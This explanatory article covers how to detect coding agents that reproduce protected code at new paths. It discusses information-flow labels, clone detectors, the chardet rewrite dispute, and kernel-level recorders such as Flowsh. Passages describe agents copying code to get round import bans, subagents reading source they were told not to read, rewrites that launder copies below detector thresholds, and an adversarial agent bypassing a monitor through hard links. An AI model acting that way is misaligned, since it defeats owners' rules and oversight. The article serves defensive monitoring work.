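# Tracking what a coding agent reads and writes to detect copied protected code

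## The rule to be enforced and the idea of lineage

A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, is a program in which a large language model works on a software project largely by itself. It reads files, runs commands, edits code and checks the results, repeating these steps until it judges the task complete. The owners of a project usually give the agent rules, some of which protect particular code by forbidding the agent to change a module or to import it into other parts of the project. But an agent that is allowed to read the module can still write the same code in another file, where neither ban applies. Lineage tracking is a way to detect these copies. It records what the agent read, carries that information forward to what the agent writes, and checks the record when new code appears.

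### Agents, trajectories and gates

A language model only produces text. The software around it, which developers call the harness, acts on that text. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. The harness passes the conversation history to the model. If the model requests a tool call, such as reading a file or running a shell command, the harness makes the call, appends the result to the history and starts again. So the contents of a file that the agent opened early in a session can still be in the model's input many steps later.

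The harness can also log each run. This time-ordered record of files read, pages fetched, commands run, edits made and outputs received is called the agent's trajectory. It need not include the model's hidden reasoning. *TrajMark* (2026), a method for attributing ownership of released trajectories, uses only the visible actions. An investigator can see from a trajectory that the agent opened one file and later wrote another, but has to infer what connected the two.

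A policy gate checks a change before it takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer-security researchers, compares such a gate to the reference monitor of classical security, a component that tests every request against a written policy. The paper treats the model as an untrusted component, so the gate must work whatever the model does and must be impossible to bypass.

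How much history a gate has to store depends on the rule. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 1,361 rules for agents in the instruction files of 64 popular repositories. About 29% concerned a single event, such as one command or one file access. "Never modify upstream source code" is one example, because the gate can enforce it by checking the path of each write. Another 38% required checking the contents of a file. A further 16% depended on the order of events or on where data came from, as in "Data read from .env must not reach the network" (.env files often hold passwords and keys). The rest concerned reasoning or style. Rules that need a history are a minority, but 81% of the repositories had at least one.

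A ban on reproducing a module fits two of these categories. A gate could enforce it by inspecting the contents of the new file or by checking where those contents came from.

### A copy at a new path

Suppose a coding agent may read a repository's core/pricing.py module but may not reproduce it outside core/. The rule has to permit reading because other code calls the module, and the agent needs to know its interface, meaning the names of its functions, what they accept and what they return. In a 30-step session, the agent reads core/pricing.py at step 5 to learn that interface, then writes 12 files. Eleven are ordinary work, but utils/price_helpers.py is a relocated copy, meaning it reproduces the protected code at another path. A relocated copy may be verbatim or rewritten.

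A gate that checks only paths will pass every step of this session. The read at step 5 is allowed, and the write to utils/price_helpers.py is outside core/, so the ban on editing does not cover it. A dependency check would also pass the session, because the new file imports nothing from core/. Copying code is one way to comply with an import ban. The breach is that the agent copied code it had read into the new file, and a gate that checks each event separately cannot detect this.

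In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) pointed out that most access controls of the time governed immediate access to objects but not the paths that information could take afterwards. To address this, Denning separated the right to access information from the right to disseminate it. Under the rule on core/pricing.py, the agent may access the file's information but may not disseminate it.

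Coding agents have the same limitation. Kim et al. (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, reviewed the defences of Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands and found that none tracked information flow. Codex asked for the user's approval when a patch would change a file outside the writable paths, but in the example utils/ would be inside them, so a patch there would not trigger the request. The survey dates from March 2026 and all three products change quickly, so these findings apply only to the versions reviewed.

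*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of why a gate should keep track of an agent's earlier actions. An agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site. It then copies a sensitive inventory over the report, at the same path, and runs the upload command again. The two upload commands are identical, so a fixed list of permitted actions would either allow both or deny both. Tether, a monitor that keeps a label on each file, applies the inventory's label to the report when the agent makes the copy, so it allows the first upload and denies the second. It also denies the second upload if the agent passes the inventory through temporary files first.

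### Two ways to look for copying

One way to detect the relocated file is content comparison, which measures how similar the new code is to the protected code, usually with a similarity score. This needs no history and works on code from any author. But it can flag code that wasn't copied. Two people who implement the same discount rules may write nearly the same function, and an independent implementation, written without access to the original, is not a copy however similar it is. Content comparison can also miss copied code, because an agent can rename, reorder and restructure it until little surface similarity remains.

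The other way to detect copying is to check what the agent had read before it wrote. The recorded chain from reads to later writes is the lineage of the new code, and renaming variables does not change it. The time order also settles some cases, since a file that the agent finished at step 3 cannot have been influenced by a read at step 5. Lineage alone cannot distinguish a copy of core/pricing.py from a file that only calls it, because both come after the same read. There is good reason to run both methods, because each is useful roughly where the other is weak.

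### Labels and the join

The tools for tracking information through a computer system are called information-flow control, and most of them descend from Denning's paper. Its model has five parts: a set of objects (such as files or program variables), a set of processes that move information between them, a set of security classes (now usually called labels), an operator that combines classes, and a relation that defines which class may flow into which. Information flows from one object to another whenever the first affects the value of the second. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can produce a flow that the relation forbids.

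Two labels are enough to show how it works. Call them *free* and *protected*. Free information may go anywhere. Protected information may go only to protected places. When a process combines several inputs, the join of their labels gives the label of the output:

- free joined with free gives free
- free joined with protected gives protected
- protected joined with protected gives protected

If the agent assembles a file from a public template and the protected body of core/pricing.py, the file is protected. In general, the file's label is the join of its inputs' labels. The join is their least upper bound, the lowest label into which all of them may flow. A lower label would let protected material escape, and a higher one would restrict the file more than necessary. A set of labels is a lattice if every pair has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound.

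Denning derived this structure by requiring the policy to be consistent. If a program may copy *a* to *b*, and then *b* to *c*, it must also be allowed to copy *a* to *c* directly. Otherwise it could do in two permitted steps what the policy forbids in one. For copied code, this means the agent can't shed the label by going through an intermediate file. If it saves the pricing functions in a notes file and builds utils/price_helpers.py from the notes ten steps later, the new file still gets the pricing functions' label.

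The model also works with more than two labels. In another of Denning's examples, a label is a set of properties (medical, financial, criminal), and information may flow only into an object that has at least the same properties. A project with several protected modules can use sets of module names as labels. The join is then the union of the sets, so a file that draws on two modules carries both names.

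Some labels should stay fixed while others change with the contents. Denning calls these static and dynamic binding, and observed that a purely dynamic system would be impractical because a user with no clearance could gain it by reading top secret data. A repository needs both kinds. A new file takes its label from what went into it, while the directory utils/ has a fixed label that allows only free code. The gate compares the file's label with the directory's.

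The comparison starts at a source and ends at a sink. A source is a read whose content the rule covers, here the read of core/pricing.py at step 5. A sink is a write or other effect that the rule checks, here any write outside core/.

### Explicit flow, implicit flow and declassification

Information can also travel without anyone copying it. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, illustrate this with a two-statement program in which *x* is either 0 or 1:

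`y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0`

When the program ends, *y* equals *x*, although no statement assigned *x* to *y*. The value passed through the condition, which makes this an implicit flow. A plain assignment such as `y := x` is an explicit flow.

In a coding agent, a flow is explicit when content from the source appears in the output, as when the body of a pricing function turns up in utils/price_helpers.py. It is implicit when the source changes what the agent does without its content appearing. For example, the agent might see that core/pricing.py rejects negative quantities and so write an order form that checks the quantity before calling the module. The form contains no line of the protected code, but it would have been different if the agent had not read the module. Denning and Denning could find implicit flows by analysing the program's text, where each condition is visible. A language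 model has no such text, so influence is much harder to establish for an agent than for an ordinary program.

Joins never lower a label, so any practical system needs declassification, the deliberate, authorised removal of a label. A maintainer might declare that the function names and signatures in core/pricing.py are free for any use, or approve the move of one rounding function to utils/. The authority has to come from outside the model. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a flow-control system for groups of agents, model-generated explanations may serve as evidence but cannot clear a label. By that standard, an agent's claim that it wrote the helpers from scratch would not be enough to remove their label.

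Deciding how broad a release should be takes judgement. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, let their agent ask a user to vouch for untrusted data, but deliberately left out the corresponding request to declassify private data. They argue that whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation that a person should approve the individual action instead. The same caution seems right for protected code, because approving one relocated function is a much smaller decision than releasing the whole module.

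### A different use of the same tools

Research on agents has mostly used these tools for two other purposes. The first is defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. The system labels text as *trusted* or *untrusted* and stops untrusted text from steering important actions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) is an early example, and Kolluri and colleagues built on its system. The second is preventing leaks of private data, which *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) addresses. Flowsh and Tether address both. The choice of sources and sinks reflects these aims. *SafeFlow* by default treats sensitive reads and access to credentials as sources. Its sinks are external transmissions, code execution, privileged execution and destructive writes, so writing an ordinary new file in utils/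 does not count as one.

The ban on copying formally resembles a secrecy rule that forbids information from leaving core/, but the two differ in what counts as harm. If a message to an outsider depends on a secret in any way, the outsider may learn something, so a system that protects secrets has good reason to block the message based on its label. The owners of core/pricing.py, however, let the agent read the module because they want it to influence the agent's other files, so that those files fit the module.

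The sinks are also far more common in a rule against copying, because every ordinary source file outside core/ is a sink. Sistla and colleagues report false alarms on 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless trajectories in two benchmarks for coding agents, but they used a policy against attacks such as data theft, so those rates are not a forecast for copying.

### Access, influence and violation

An accusation of copying contains claims of access, influence and violation, and each needs its own evidence. Access means that the agent had the content of core/pricing.py available when it wrote the new file. Influence means that reading core/pricing.py shaped what the agent wrote in that file. Violation means that what the agent wrote breaks the rule.

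Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how to trace what agents do, draw similar lines between the relations that a record can contain:

- *Use* means that the harness supplied an item to a step. It implies no influence, and the harness can log it directly.
- *Depend-on* means that the step would have gone differently had the item been absent or different. Someone has to infer this, for instance by removing the item and running the step again.
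- *Derive* means that the new content is a transformation of the old, by copying, extraction, summary or translation. Similar subject matter does not establish it, and neither does the mere presence of the source in the model's context.

The survey's counterexample for the last relation is a statement that the model produced from its stored knowledge while a document on the subject happened to be in the context. Similar cases are common in code. For example, a model may know a standard way to round currency from its training and write it while core/pricing.py is in the context, without taking anything from the file.

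In the running example, access holds for all 12 files, and one log entry shows this. Influence holds for the relocated copy and probably for several others, such as any file that calls the pricing functions correctly, but the log entry does not show which. Violation holds for only one file. A gate that treated access as proof of violation would flag all 12 files and be wrong about 11. Tether is designed to make a mild form of this error. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes a flow between them even when the bytes are unrelated. That caution is reasonable for protecting a secret but would be useless for deciding whether code was copied.

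Whether a violation requires influence depends on the wording of the rule. "There shall be no second version of the pricing logic outside core/" is about the state of the repository, so a duplicate breaks it regardless of lineage, even if the agent never opened the original. "Do not copy core/pricing.py" is about how the new code came about, and an independent implementation complies with it. The example's rule against reproducing the module is of this second kind, so finding a violation requires evidence of influence as well as evidence about the code itself.

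After step 5, the agent can no longer claim that it implemented utils/price_helpers.py independently, because an independent implementation is one whose author had no access to the original. This removes a defence, but it does not show that the file is a copy.

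## What comparing the finished code can show

Of the 12 files the agent wrote after it read core/pricing.py, one is a copy. The simplest way to find it is to compare each file with the module. This needs no history of the agent's activity, so it works even when the code came from a source the log doesn't record, such as an earlier session or the model's training data. A maintainer can easily check the result by reading the matching passages side by side.

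Many relocated copies should be easy to catch by comparing the finished code. An agent that copies the pricing functions into utils/ because it isn't allowed to import them has no particular reason to disguise them. It may leave them verbatim or change a few names, and comparison tools handle both cases well.

### Four types of clone

Researchers call similar pieces of code clones. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, set out the usual four types. Suppose that core/pricing.py contains this function:

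```
def net(price, rate):
    return price - price * rate
```

- A Type 1 clone differs only in spacing, layout and comments.
- A Type 2 clone also changes names or literal values, so that `net(price, rate)` might become `after_discount(amount, discount)`.
- A Type 3 clone adds, deletes or changes statements, for example by inserting a line that rejects negative prices.
- A Type 4 clone does the same job with different syntax, such as `return price * (1 - rate)`.

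Type 4 is the hard case. Someone who never saw the module could easily write `price * (1 - rate)`, and so could an agent reworking the original line. Because the code would be identical, comparing the text can't show which happened.

### Token runs and fingerprints

JPlag, a widely used plagiarism detector, converts each program into a sequence of tokens that stand for syntactic elements such as a function definition, an assignment or a return. It then finds runs of tokens that both programs share, ignoring runs below a minimum length, and reports how much of each program the remaining runs cover. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026) used the default minimum for Python, which is 12 tokens. Variable names and comments do not affect the tokens, so renaming everything in a file leaves its score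 unchanged.

The score can be calculated as a share of either the original module or the file that contains the copy. If an agent copies a whole 600-token module into a 6,000-token file, the shared code covers 100% of the module but only 10% of the file, for a mean of 55%. The larger percentage is the better one to check for relocated code, because it stays high both when the agent puts the module in a long file and when it puts one copied function in a short file of its own. If the agent adds one copied function to a long file, neither the mean nor the larger percentage helps much, and a reviewer needs to see the matching passages.

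MOSS, a service that checks mainly programming assignments for plagiarism, does show those passages. It finds them with winnowing, a method that Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing* (2003), designed for comparing large numbers of documents without storing every part of each one. MOSS first strips out details that should not matter, such as spaces, and can replace every variable name with the same letter. The line `return price - price * rate` becomes `returnV-V*V`, and so does `return amount - amount * discount`. It then cuts the string into overlapping pieces of *k* characters and hashes each piece, which means converting it to a number. With *k* = 5 there are seven pieces. The hash values here are invented:

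| Piece | `retur` | `eturn` | `turnV` | `urnV-` | `rnV-V` | `nV-V*` | `V-V*V` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | 62 | 19 | 81 | 35 | 44 | 73 | 28 |

Finally, winnowing slides a window of *w* hashes along the sequence and keeps the smallest hash in each position. With *w* = 4:

- (62, 19, 81, 35) gives 19
- (19, 81, 35, 44) gives 19 again
- (81, 35, 44, 73) gives 35
- (35, 44, 73, 28) gives 28

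The line's fingerprints are 19, 35 and 28, and the renamed copy has the same three. The choice of hash depends only on the contents of the window, so the line can be anywhere in the file. If two files share a stretch of at least *w* + *k* − 1 characters, here eight, it contains a complete window, and both files keep the same hash from that window. Simpler schemes lack this guarantee. A tool that kept every fourth hash would lose all its matches if someone added one character at the top of the file. Schleimer and colleagues also tried keeping only the hashes divisible by 50, and found a stretch of almost 30,000 characters of web text with no fingerprints.

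The guarantee covers only shared text. The Type 4 version of the line becomes `returnV*(1-V)`, which has only the seven characters `returnV` in common with the original. Many Python functions contain those characters, so *k* has to be large enough to exclude common idioms. Schleimer and colleagues had no formal experiments on this point, but in their experience each kind of document has a fairly sharp threshold for *k*. Matches above it probably come from copying, and false alarms multiply just below it.

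MOSS can also ignore copying that the rules allow. A course instructor submits the starter code, and MOSS discards any match to it. The owners of core/pricing.py could exclude its function signatures in the same way, since other files may legitimately repeat them.

### Searching a large collection

Unlike a project with one protected module, a company with millions of protected files doesn't know in advance which original to compare against, and the time a MOSS search takes grows roughly in proportion to the size of the collection. Gurioli and colleagues built a two-stage system to speed this up. The first stage uses SourceTracker, a model with 300 million parameters that turns each piece of code into a vector (a list of numbers), with similar code getting similar vectors. A database then quickly finds the 100 snippets whose vectors are closest to the query's. The second stage uses winnowing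 to rank those 100 by the share of fingerprints each has in common with the query. It uses the same *k* and *w* as the example above, but deals with idioms by discarding any hash that occurs in more than 0.5% of documents.

They tested it on 100,000 snippets, using verbatim or partly renamed fragments as queries. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the true source comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on, and averages over all queries. The combined system scored 10.5% on fragments of seven tokens, 68.9% on 30 tokens and 89.6% on 60. Winnowing alone scored 20.4%, 68.3% and 84.2%, so the first stage lowers the score on very short fragments and raises it on longer ones. Sixty tokens is about six or seven lines, which suggests that a single short function is enough to trace. OLMoTrace, a system that searches for exact matches, scored only 44.3% on renamed fragments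 of 60 tokens, because every changed name breaks the match.

These results cover only Types 1 and 2. Gurioli and colleagues left out the other two because a heavily changed fragment may come from one source or generalise over many, so there may be no single original to find. The system also needs access to the collection that holds the original.

### The chardet dispute

The best-known recent argument about content comparison concerns chardet, a Python library that guesses which character encoding a text uses. Mark Pilgrim wrote it, and version 1.0 appeared in 2006. It was licensed under the LGPL, a copyleft licence that lets people modify and redistribute the code only if they keep derived versions under the same terms. In March 2026 the long-time maintainer, Dan Blanchard, released version 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT licence. Corbet (2026) reported in *The relicensing of chardet* that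 the release started a long discussion about whether a rewrite by a language model can remove copyleft obligations.

Blanchard presented the new version as a ground-up rewrite, made with the coding agent Claude. Pilgrim objected that a rewrite by people who had been exposed to the LGPL code was still bound by its licence. According to Moumoula and colleagues, Blanchard replied by citing a JPlag comparison of version 7.0.0 with its predecessor, in which the highest similarity score was 1.29%.

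Blanchard later published an account based on the session transcripts. Chardet was in Claude's training data, and Claude's subagents, the helper agents it starts for parts of a task, had read old source code in three sessions despite instructions not to. According to Blanchard, this code was either the library's public interface or files that Blanchard had mostly written. Two more similarity measures showed almost no overlap, and Blanchard concluded that chardet 7 was not a derivative work. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the LGPL's third version, also saw no basis for requiring the LGPL. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted, Fontana noted that nobody had identified copyrightable material from the earlier versions in the new one. By then chardet had changed its licence again, to 0BSD, which does not require attribution.

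Fontana's argument concerns what survives in the finished code, so that is the right place to look. The rule on core/pricing.py also concerns how the new code was written. Only the transcripts showed that the agent had opened the old files, which could not be inferred from the 1.29% figure.

### Sixty-nine rewrites with the original at hand

Moumoula and colleagues, at the University of Luxembourg, designed an experiment starting from the chardet case. They gave coding agents a copyleft project, asked them to rewrite it in the same language, and had them repair the result until it passed a fixed set of tests. No person edited the code. The original stayed in the workspace, where the agents could read it throughout. If these rewrites still get low similarity scores, then a low score cannot show that an agent worked without the original.

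The first part of the experiment used one project, five agents and three kinds of instruction. All 15 rewrites passed the tests after repair, and the initial rewrite took a median of 18 minutes. Median JPlag similarity was 64% when the instruction kept the file layout, 51% when it also asked for a different programming style, and 22% when it asked for a new architecture. JPlag therefore still detected most of the rewrites made under the first two instructions. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's rewrites scored between 8% and 22% under all three instructions. Each combination was run only once, so the experiment can't show how typical any of these scores was.

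In the second part, each of three agents did the ground-up rewrite three times on each of six projects, which gave 54 more rewrites. The threshold was 25% for the mean of JPlag's two directional similarity scores.

| Project | Median similarity | Lowest | Highest | Rewrites below 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Live-Cam | 9.1% | 1.8% | 29.4% | 7 of 9 |
| Algo | 6.8% | 2.2% | 48.2% | 7 of 9 |
| AgenticSeek | 14.0% | 5.7% | 28.3% | 8 of 9 |
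| ChatTTS | 16.5% | 9.1% | 36.7% | 7 of 9 |
| PDFMathTranslate | 11.1% | 4.8% | 19.0% | 9 of 9 |
| Heretic | 26.0% | 5.5% | 80.4% | 4 of 9 |

Of the 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25% against their originals, and 34 of those also passed the tests. Rewrites of different projects, which have no common source, scored up to 10.5% against each other. Twenty-two of the 54 scored no higher than that against their own originals, within the range JPlag gave unrelated code. Chardet's 1.29% is also in that range, so it fits an independent implementation and a rewrite made from the original equally well.

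The scores were also unstable. On Algo, three runs of Claude with identical instructions gave 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Moumoula and colleagues attributed 61% of the variation in scores to differences between repeated runs of the same configuration (one project with one agent), 14% to the project, 0.1% to the agent and the rest to the interaction between project and agent. In 7 of the 18 configurations, the three runs fell on both sides of the 25% threshold. The same happened in 12 configurations with a threshold of 15% and in 5 with a threshold of 30%.

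Scores vary between identical runs partly because agents sometimes left files from the original in the finished project, as in the Heretic run that scored 80.4%. Excluding Heretic lowers the share of variation that comes from differences between identical runs, but only to 52%. Someone who publishes a score could also have run the agent several times and reported only the lowest result. In every configuration, at least one of the three runs scored below 25%.

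High and low scores should therefore be interpreted differently. Moumoula and colleagues regard a high score as evidence of copying and a low one as evidence of neither copying nor independence. The claim about low scores is well supported, but their experiment provides less support for the claim about high scores because it did not measure how often independent implementations of the same task get high scores.

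### Similarity that comes from the task

Other traces may survive a rewrite that removes the token runs. The Luxembourg group tried two. The first was the set of outside libraries that the original imports. The second was a list of 97 to 172 distinctive facts about each project, such as unusual strings, numbers, configuration values and the names of functions it calls. The group calls this list a fingerprint, but it is unrelated to the hashes in winnowing.

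Rewrites kept 54% of the original's imports and 48% of its distinctive facts, while unrelated projects contained only 10% and 13%. Both measures looked promising at first, but the comparison was unfair because unrelated projects do different things. A face-swapping program will import OpenCV, an image-processing library, whoever writes it. The fair comparison is with another program for the same task, so one of the researchers wrote a new implementation of each project from a description of what it should do.

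The difference disappeared when the rewrites were compared with these controls. The controls contained the same share of imports as the rewrites, and slightly more of a larger list of distinctive facts (49.7% against 44.5% for the rewrites). The usual measure of how well a score separates two groups is the AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a random member of the first group scores higher than a random member of the second. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.45 for imports and 0.40 for distinctive facts.

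With six controls, these estimates are very uncertain, and the interval for distinctive facts runs from 0.15 to 0.67. The person who wrote the controls had read the originals, so the controls are not strictly independent implementations. The same person extended them after seeing the first results, and the extension reversed the direction of the difference on Deep-Live-Cam. On Algo, all nine rewrites kept more distinctive facts than the control did. So the experiment does not prove that no such signal exists, but it does show that a comparison with unrelated code can make a signal look much better than it is.

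Moumoula and colleagues conclude that evidence about the process is more valuable than evidence about the output, because only the session record showed that the agent had the original. They note that clean-room practice, in which the people who write the new code never see the old code, also depends on documenting that separation, not on how different the result looks.

### Why ranking first does not prove derivation

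Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Launder-Bench*, tested a larger range of detectors on a related question. They collected 282 Python and Java repositories and had a coding agent produce new versions, some in the same language and some in JavaScript. The agent first described what each repository did, then wrote the new version from that description with the source hidden. Hu and colleagues still count the new version as derived, because the description came from the source. Denning's model leads to the same conclusion, since the description would carry the source's label and pass it to the new code.

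The benchmark has two tasks. In the first, a detector scores pairs of repositories, and the 1,128 derived pairs should score higher than pairs of independent repositories. The second has 229 attribution queries, each of which gives the detector a rewrite and 20 candidates from which it must pick the source.

Some candidate always comes first, even if none of them is the source. To deal with this, Hu and colleagues measured how similar independent code can be. For each source *s*, they found other repositories in the same domain and compared them with it. The highest score that a detector *d* gives to any of them is the reference band:

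β_d(*s*) = max d(*s*, *N*), over all the independent repositories *N* for that source

A detector gets credit for a calibrated attribution only if it ranks the true source first and the score is above this band. The Python library jwcrypto, which handles signed and encrypted web tokens, shows why the second condition matters. CodeBERT, a model that turns code into vectors, gave the rewrite a similarity of 0.9956 to jwcrypto, but the band was 0.9958. At least one independent library therefore scored as more similar to jwcrypto than the rewrite did.

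The table gives results for the three vector models and for TF–IDF, a standard measure of shared vocabulary that gives rare words more weight.

| Detector | AUROC on pairs | Source ranked first | Ranked first and above the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.661 | 22% | 1% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.591 | 9% | 2% |
| CodeBERT | 0.583 | 6% | 1% |
| TF–IDF | 0.493 | 5% | 0% |

UniXcoder had the best AUROC of any detector that could process the whole benchmark. It identified the source among 20 candidates 22% of the time, well above the 5% expected from guessing. This could help a reviewer decide which repository to look at first, but it would be poor grounds for an accusation.

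Two further tests show that the top-ranked repository can be the wrong one. In 20 of the queries, Hu and colleagues removed the true source and let the detectors name one of the remaining 19 repositories or decline to answer. CodeBERT named a wrong repository five times and UniXcoder twice. They also varied the number of candidates. With randomly chosen competitors, UniXcoder ranked the source first 84% of the time with two candidates, 42% with 20, and 7% with 1,382. The rewrites were the same each time, but a larger pool was more likely to contain an independent repository that looked closer to the rewrite than the source did.

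As in the Luxembourg experiment, much of the remaining similarity came from the task. About half of the word overlap between a typical source and its rewrite came from words that also appeared in the description or the tests. Rewrites that stayed in Java kept more of a signal. GraphCodeBERT placed 50% of them above the band, but it also placed 24% of the independent comparisons there.

The benchmark probably makes detection harder than it would be for a full copy, because the typical rewrite was only about 1% of the size of its source. Each rewrite had to reproduce at least half of the tested outputs, and 62% reproduced all of them, so many are small programs that imitate a tested part of a large one. Size does not explain all of the difficulty, since only 5 of 88 rewrites rose above UniXcoder's band, up from none, when Hu and colleagues compared them with just the source files that the tests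 used. The three vector models date from 2020 to 2022, and better detectors may exist or be possible.

### From whole repositories to one module

Neither experiment closely resembles the session with core/pricing.py. Both dealt with whole repositories and asked the agent for a rewrite, so they show what agents can produce on request, not how often an agent disguises copied code during ordinary work. The samples are also narrow. The Luxembourg projects were six Python programs of fewer than 15,000 lines, five of them built on machine-learning libraries, and all the agents ran inside GitHub Copilot. Launder-Bench has far more repositories, but one agent, Codex, made all the rewrites in the released set.

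A single module is easier to check in that nobody has to search for the original, but it is harder in other ways. A copied function may be only a few lines long, and SourceTracker's scores fall sharply for code shorter than 30 tokens. Files in the same repository also tend to share vocabulary, libraries and coding habits. An order form and a pricing module will both mention quantities, currencies and discounts, even if no code was copied.

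To allow for this, a project could build a reference band by comparing core/pricing.py with existing files whose authors had not read it. It would then treat a new file as suspicious only if it scored higher than all of them. Neither study tested this on single files, and a band based on a few comparisons is fragile. In Launder-Bench, dropping the most similar independent repository from each source's band raised one detector's correct detections from 46 to 71 out of 417 and its false alarms from 255 to 354 out of 2,037.

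A company that compares every new file with everything it protects will have the same problem UniXcoder had with 1,382 repositories, where chance resemblances make the true source hard to pick out. If the company knows which protected files the agent had read, it can compare the new file with only those. In the pricing example, there is only one.

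## Recording what the agent reads and writes

A gate needs a record of what the agent has read so that it can compare a new file with only the protected code in that record. Programming teachers have a similar problem with students who copy, and a tool built for teachers shows both how such a record helps and how a copy can escape it.

### A forerunner in the classroom

*PasteTrace* (McDonald, Robertson and Peruma, 2025) describes a programming editor for beginners, modified to log how each file came about. The editor gives every computer and every project an identifier. When a student copies code, the editor hides these identifiers in the copied text as zero-width spaces, which take up no room on the screen. If someone pastes the text into another project, the editor finds the identifiers and logs where the code came from. It also logs the time, position and content of every edit, so a teacher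 can replay how the whole file was written.

McDonald and colleagues tried the PasteTrace editor in two university courses, where they told students they were free to plagiarise the assignment. They judged 16 of the 22 submitted programs to be copied. PasteTrace's automatic check caught 15 of them. It also flagged one honest student, who had pasted a large section from an earlier project and then spent about eight hours improving it. MOSS caught 9 copied programs with two false positives when every reported match counted, and 5 with no false positives when only large matches counted. MOSS compares submissions with each other, so it could not detect a program that only one student had taken from the web. The comparison somewhat favours PasteTrace, because McDonald and colleagues used its logs to help decide which programs were copies, and the students had no reason to hide anything.

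The copy that the check missed came from a student who had typed along with a video. There was no paste to log, although a replay showed the code being entered in an unusually direct order from top to bottom. The researchers also found that email programs strip out the zero-width spaces, so the editor logs the paste as coming from outside but cannot trace it to another student.

A coding agent nearly always copies the way the student with the video did. Unless the agent runs a copy command, the model generates every line of a new file, even when it is reproducing code in its context. A recorder for agents therefore can't rely on detecting pastes, and has to log both the text that reached the model and what the agent wrote.

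### Three places to record

The simplest place to record what the agent reads and writes is the tool-call log. Every call and its result already pass through the harness, so logging both adds almost no overhead, and a reviewer can follow the log without special training. If the agent opens core/pricing.py with the harness's file-reading tool, the logged call will include the file's path. But if the agent runs `python tools/make_docs.py`, and that script opens core/pricing.py and prints its functions, the logged call will include only the script's path. The printed code will be in the logged output, but nothing will connect it to core/pricing.py.

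A recorder can avoid this by working at the level of the operating system. To open a file, a program has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Tracing these calls therefore catches the opening of core/pricing.py whichever script does it. The trace doesn't include the conversation with the model, so it can't show whether the contents reached the model or what the model did with them.

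Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, ran the same task under both kinds of recorder. A script started by an agent wrote a file and renamed it, and a separate program that the agent had not started later read the file. Langfuse, a widely used tool for tracing agents, recorded the prompts and model calls but not the renaming or the later read. Agent-Warden, which works in the kernel, recorded both of these events in all 30 runs of each set-up, but no prompts. The researchers scripted the task to produce these events, so the result shows what each recorder can miss but not how often that happens in real sessions. *AgentSight* (2025), an earlier monitor, describes the same division between tools that trace the application and tools that trace the system.

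A third recorder should track the web pages the agent reads, since a public copy of the protected code may be online. A network proxy, a program that all web traffic must pass through, can log what the agent's programs fetch.

| Place | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call log | Each request from the model and the text it got back | Files opened inside scripts and tests |
| System-call tracing | Files that any process opened or changed | Prompts and responses, and so what reached the model |
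| Network proxy | Sites and pages that programs contacted | Anything already on the machine |

### Flowsh as a recorder

Flowsh, which Kim and colleagues built at Microsoft, combines a file monitor with a proxy. Its purpose is to control private and untrusted data, but the same machinery can record reads of protected code. When the agent runs `python tools/make_docs.py`, the following happens:

1. Flowsh starts the command in a new sandbox, an isolated environment that contains only the files the agent may use and one network connection, which leads to the proxy. The command can't exchange data with programs outside, so it has no inputs that Flowsh doesn't monitor.
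2. A monitor in the kernel logs each file that the command opens for reading. It uses eBPF, a feature of Linux that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. Files opened by any process that the command starts also count, as do programs it executes and directories it lists.
3. The proxy logs the origin of each network connection, such as https://github.com, before the command receives any data from it.
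4. The command's own changes go into a temporary layer on top of the real files, which Flowsh creates with a Linux feature called OverlayFS. The command can read back what it has written, but other programs can't.
5. When the command ends, Flowsh lists the files in that layer that the command created, changed or deleted, and checks them against the policy. It then applies them to the real files, asks for approval or discards them.

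The monitor identifies files by inode. In Linux, an inode represents the file itself, and a path is only a name that leads to it. If the agent creates a link called tmp/a.py that points to core/pricing.py and opens the link, the monitor logs the inode of core/pricing.py. Such links are easy to miss. Sistla and colleagues tested Tether against an adversarial agent and found gaps, including a failure to account for hard links (additional names for the same inode). Fixing these gaps over three versions reduced the agent's success rate from 40% to zero.

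An inode doesn't reliably identify the code, however. A true copy has its own inode, and Git may replace core/pricing.py with a new file at the same path when it switches branches. It makes sense to also log the path and a hash of the contents, so that a reviewer can tell which version the agent had.

When a command opens a file for reading, Flowsh logs the entire file as read, even if the program uses none of it. Agent-Warden counts a read only if it returned at least one byte. That avoids some false entries, but Cui and colleagues acknowledge that it misses programs that map a file into memory. Flowsh's rule covers those programs because they have to open the file first. However, under that rule, an agent that searches the whole repository for the word "currency" will appear to have read all of core/pricing.py, even if the search found nothing there. For a gate, this error is safer than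 missing a read, but anyone who later wants to accuse the agent of copying will need to know which lines the search returned.

The monitor writes its log to a 64 MiB buffer, which can fill up faster than Flowsh empties it. To prevent this, Flowsh pauses the command when the buffer is 75% full and resumes it at 25%. If a record is lost anyway, Flowsh treats the command as if it may have read any file. Under a rule against copying, the command would then count as having read core/pricing.py and every other protected module. A gap in the log doesn't show whether the agent read protected code, so assumed reads should be recorded separately from observed ones.

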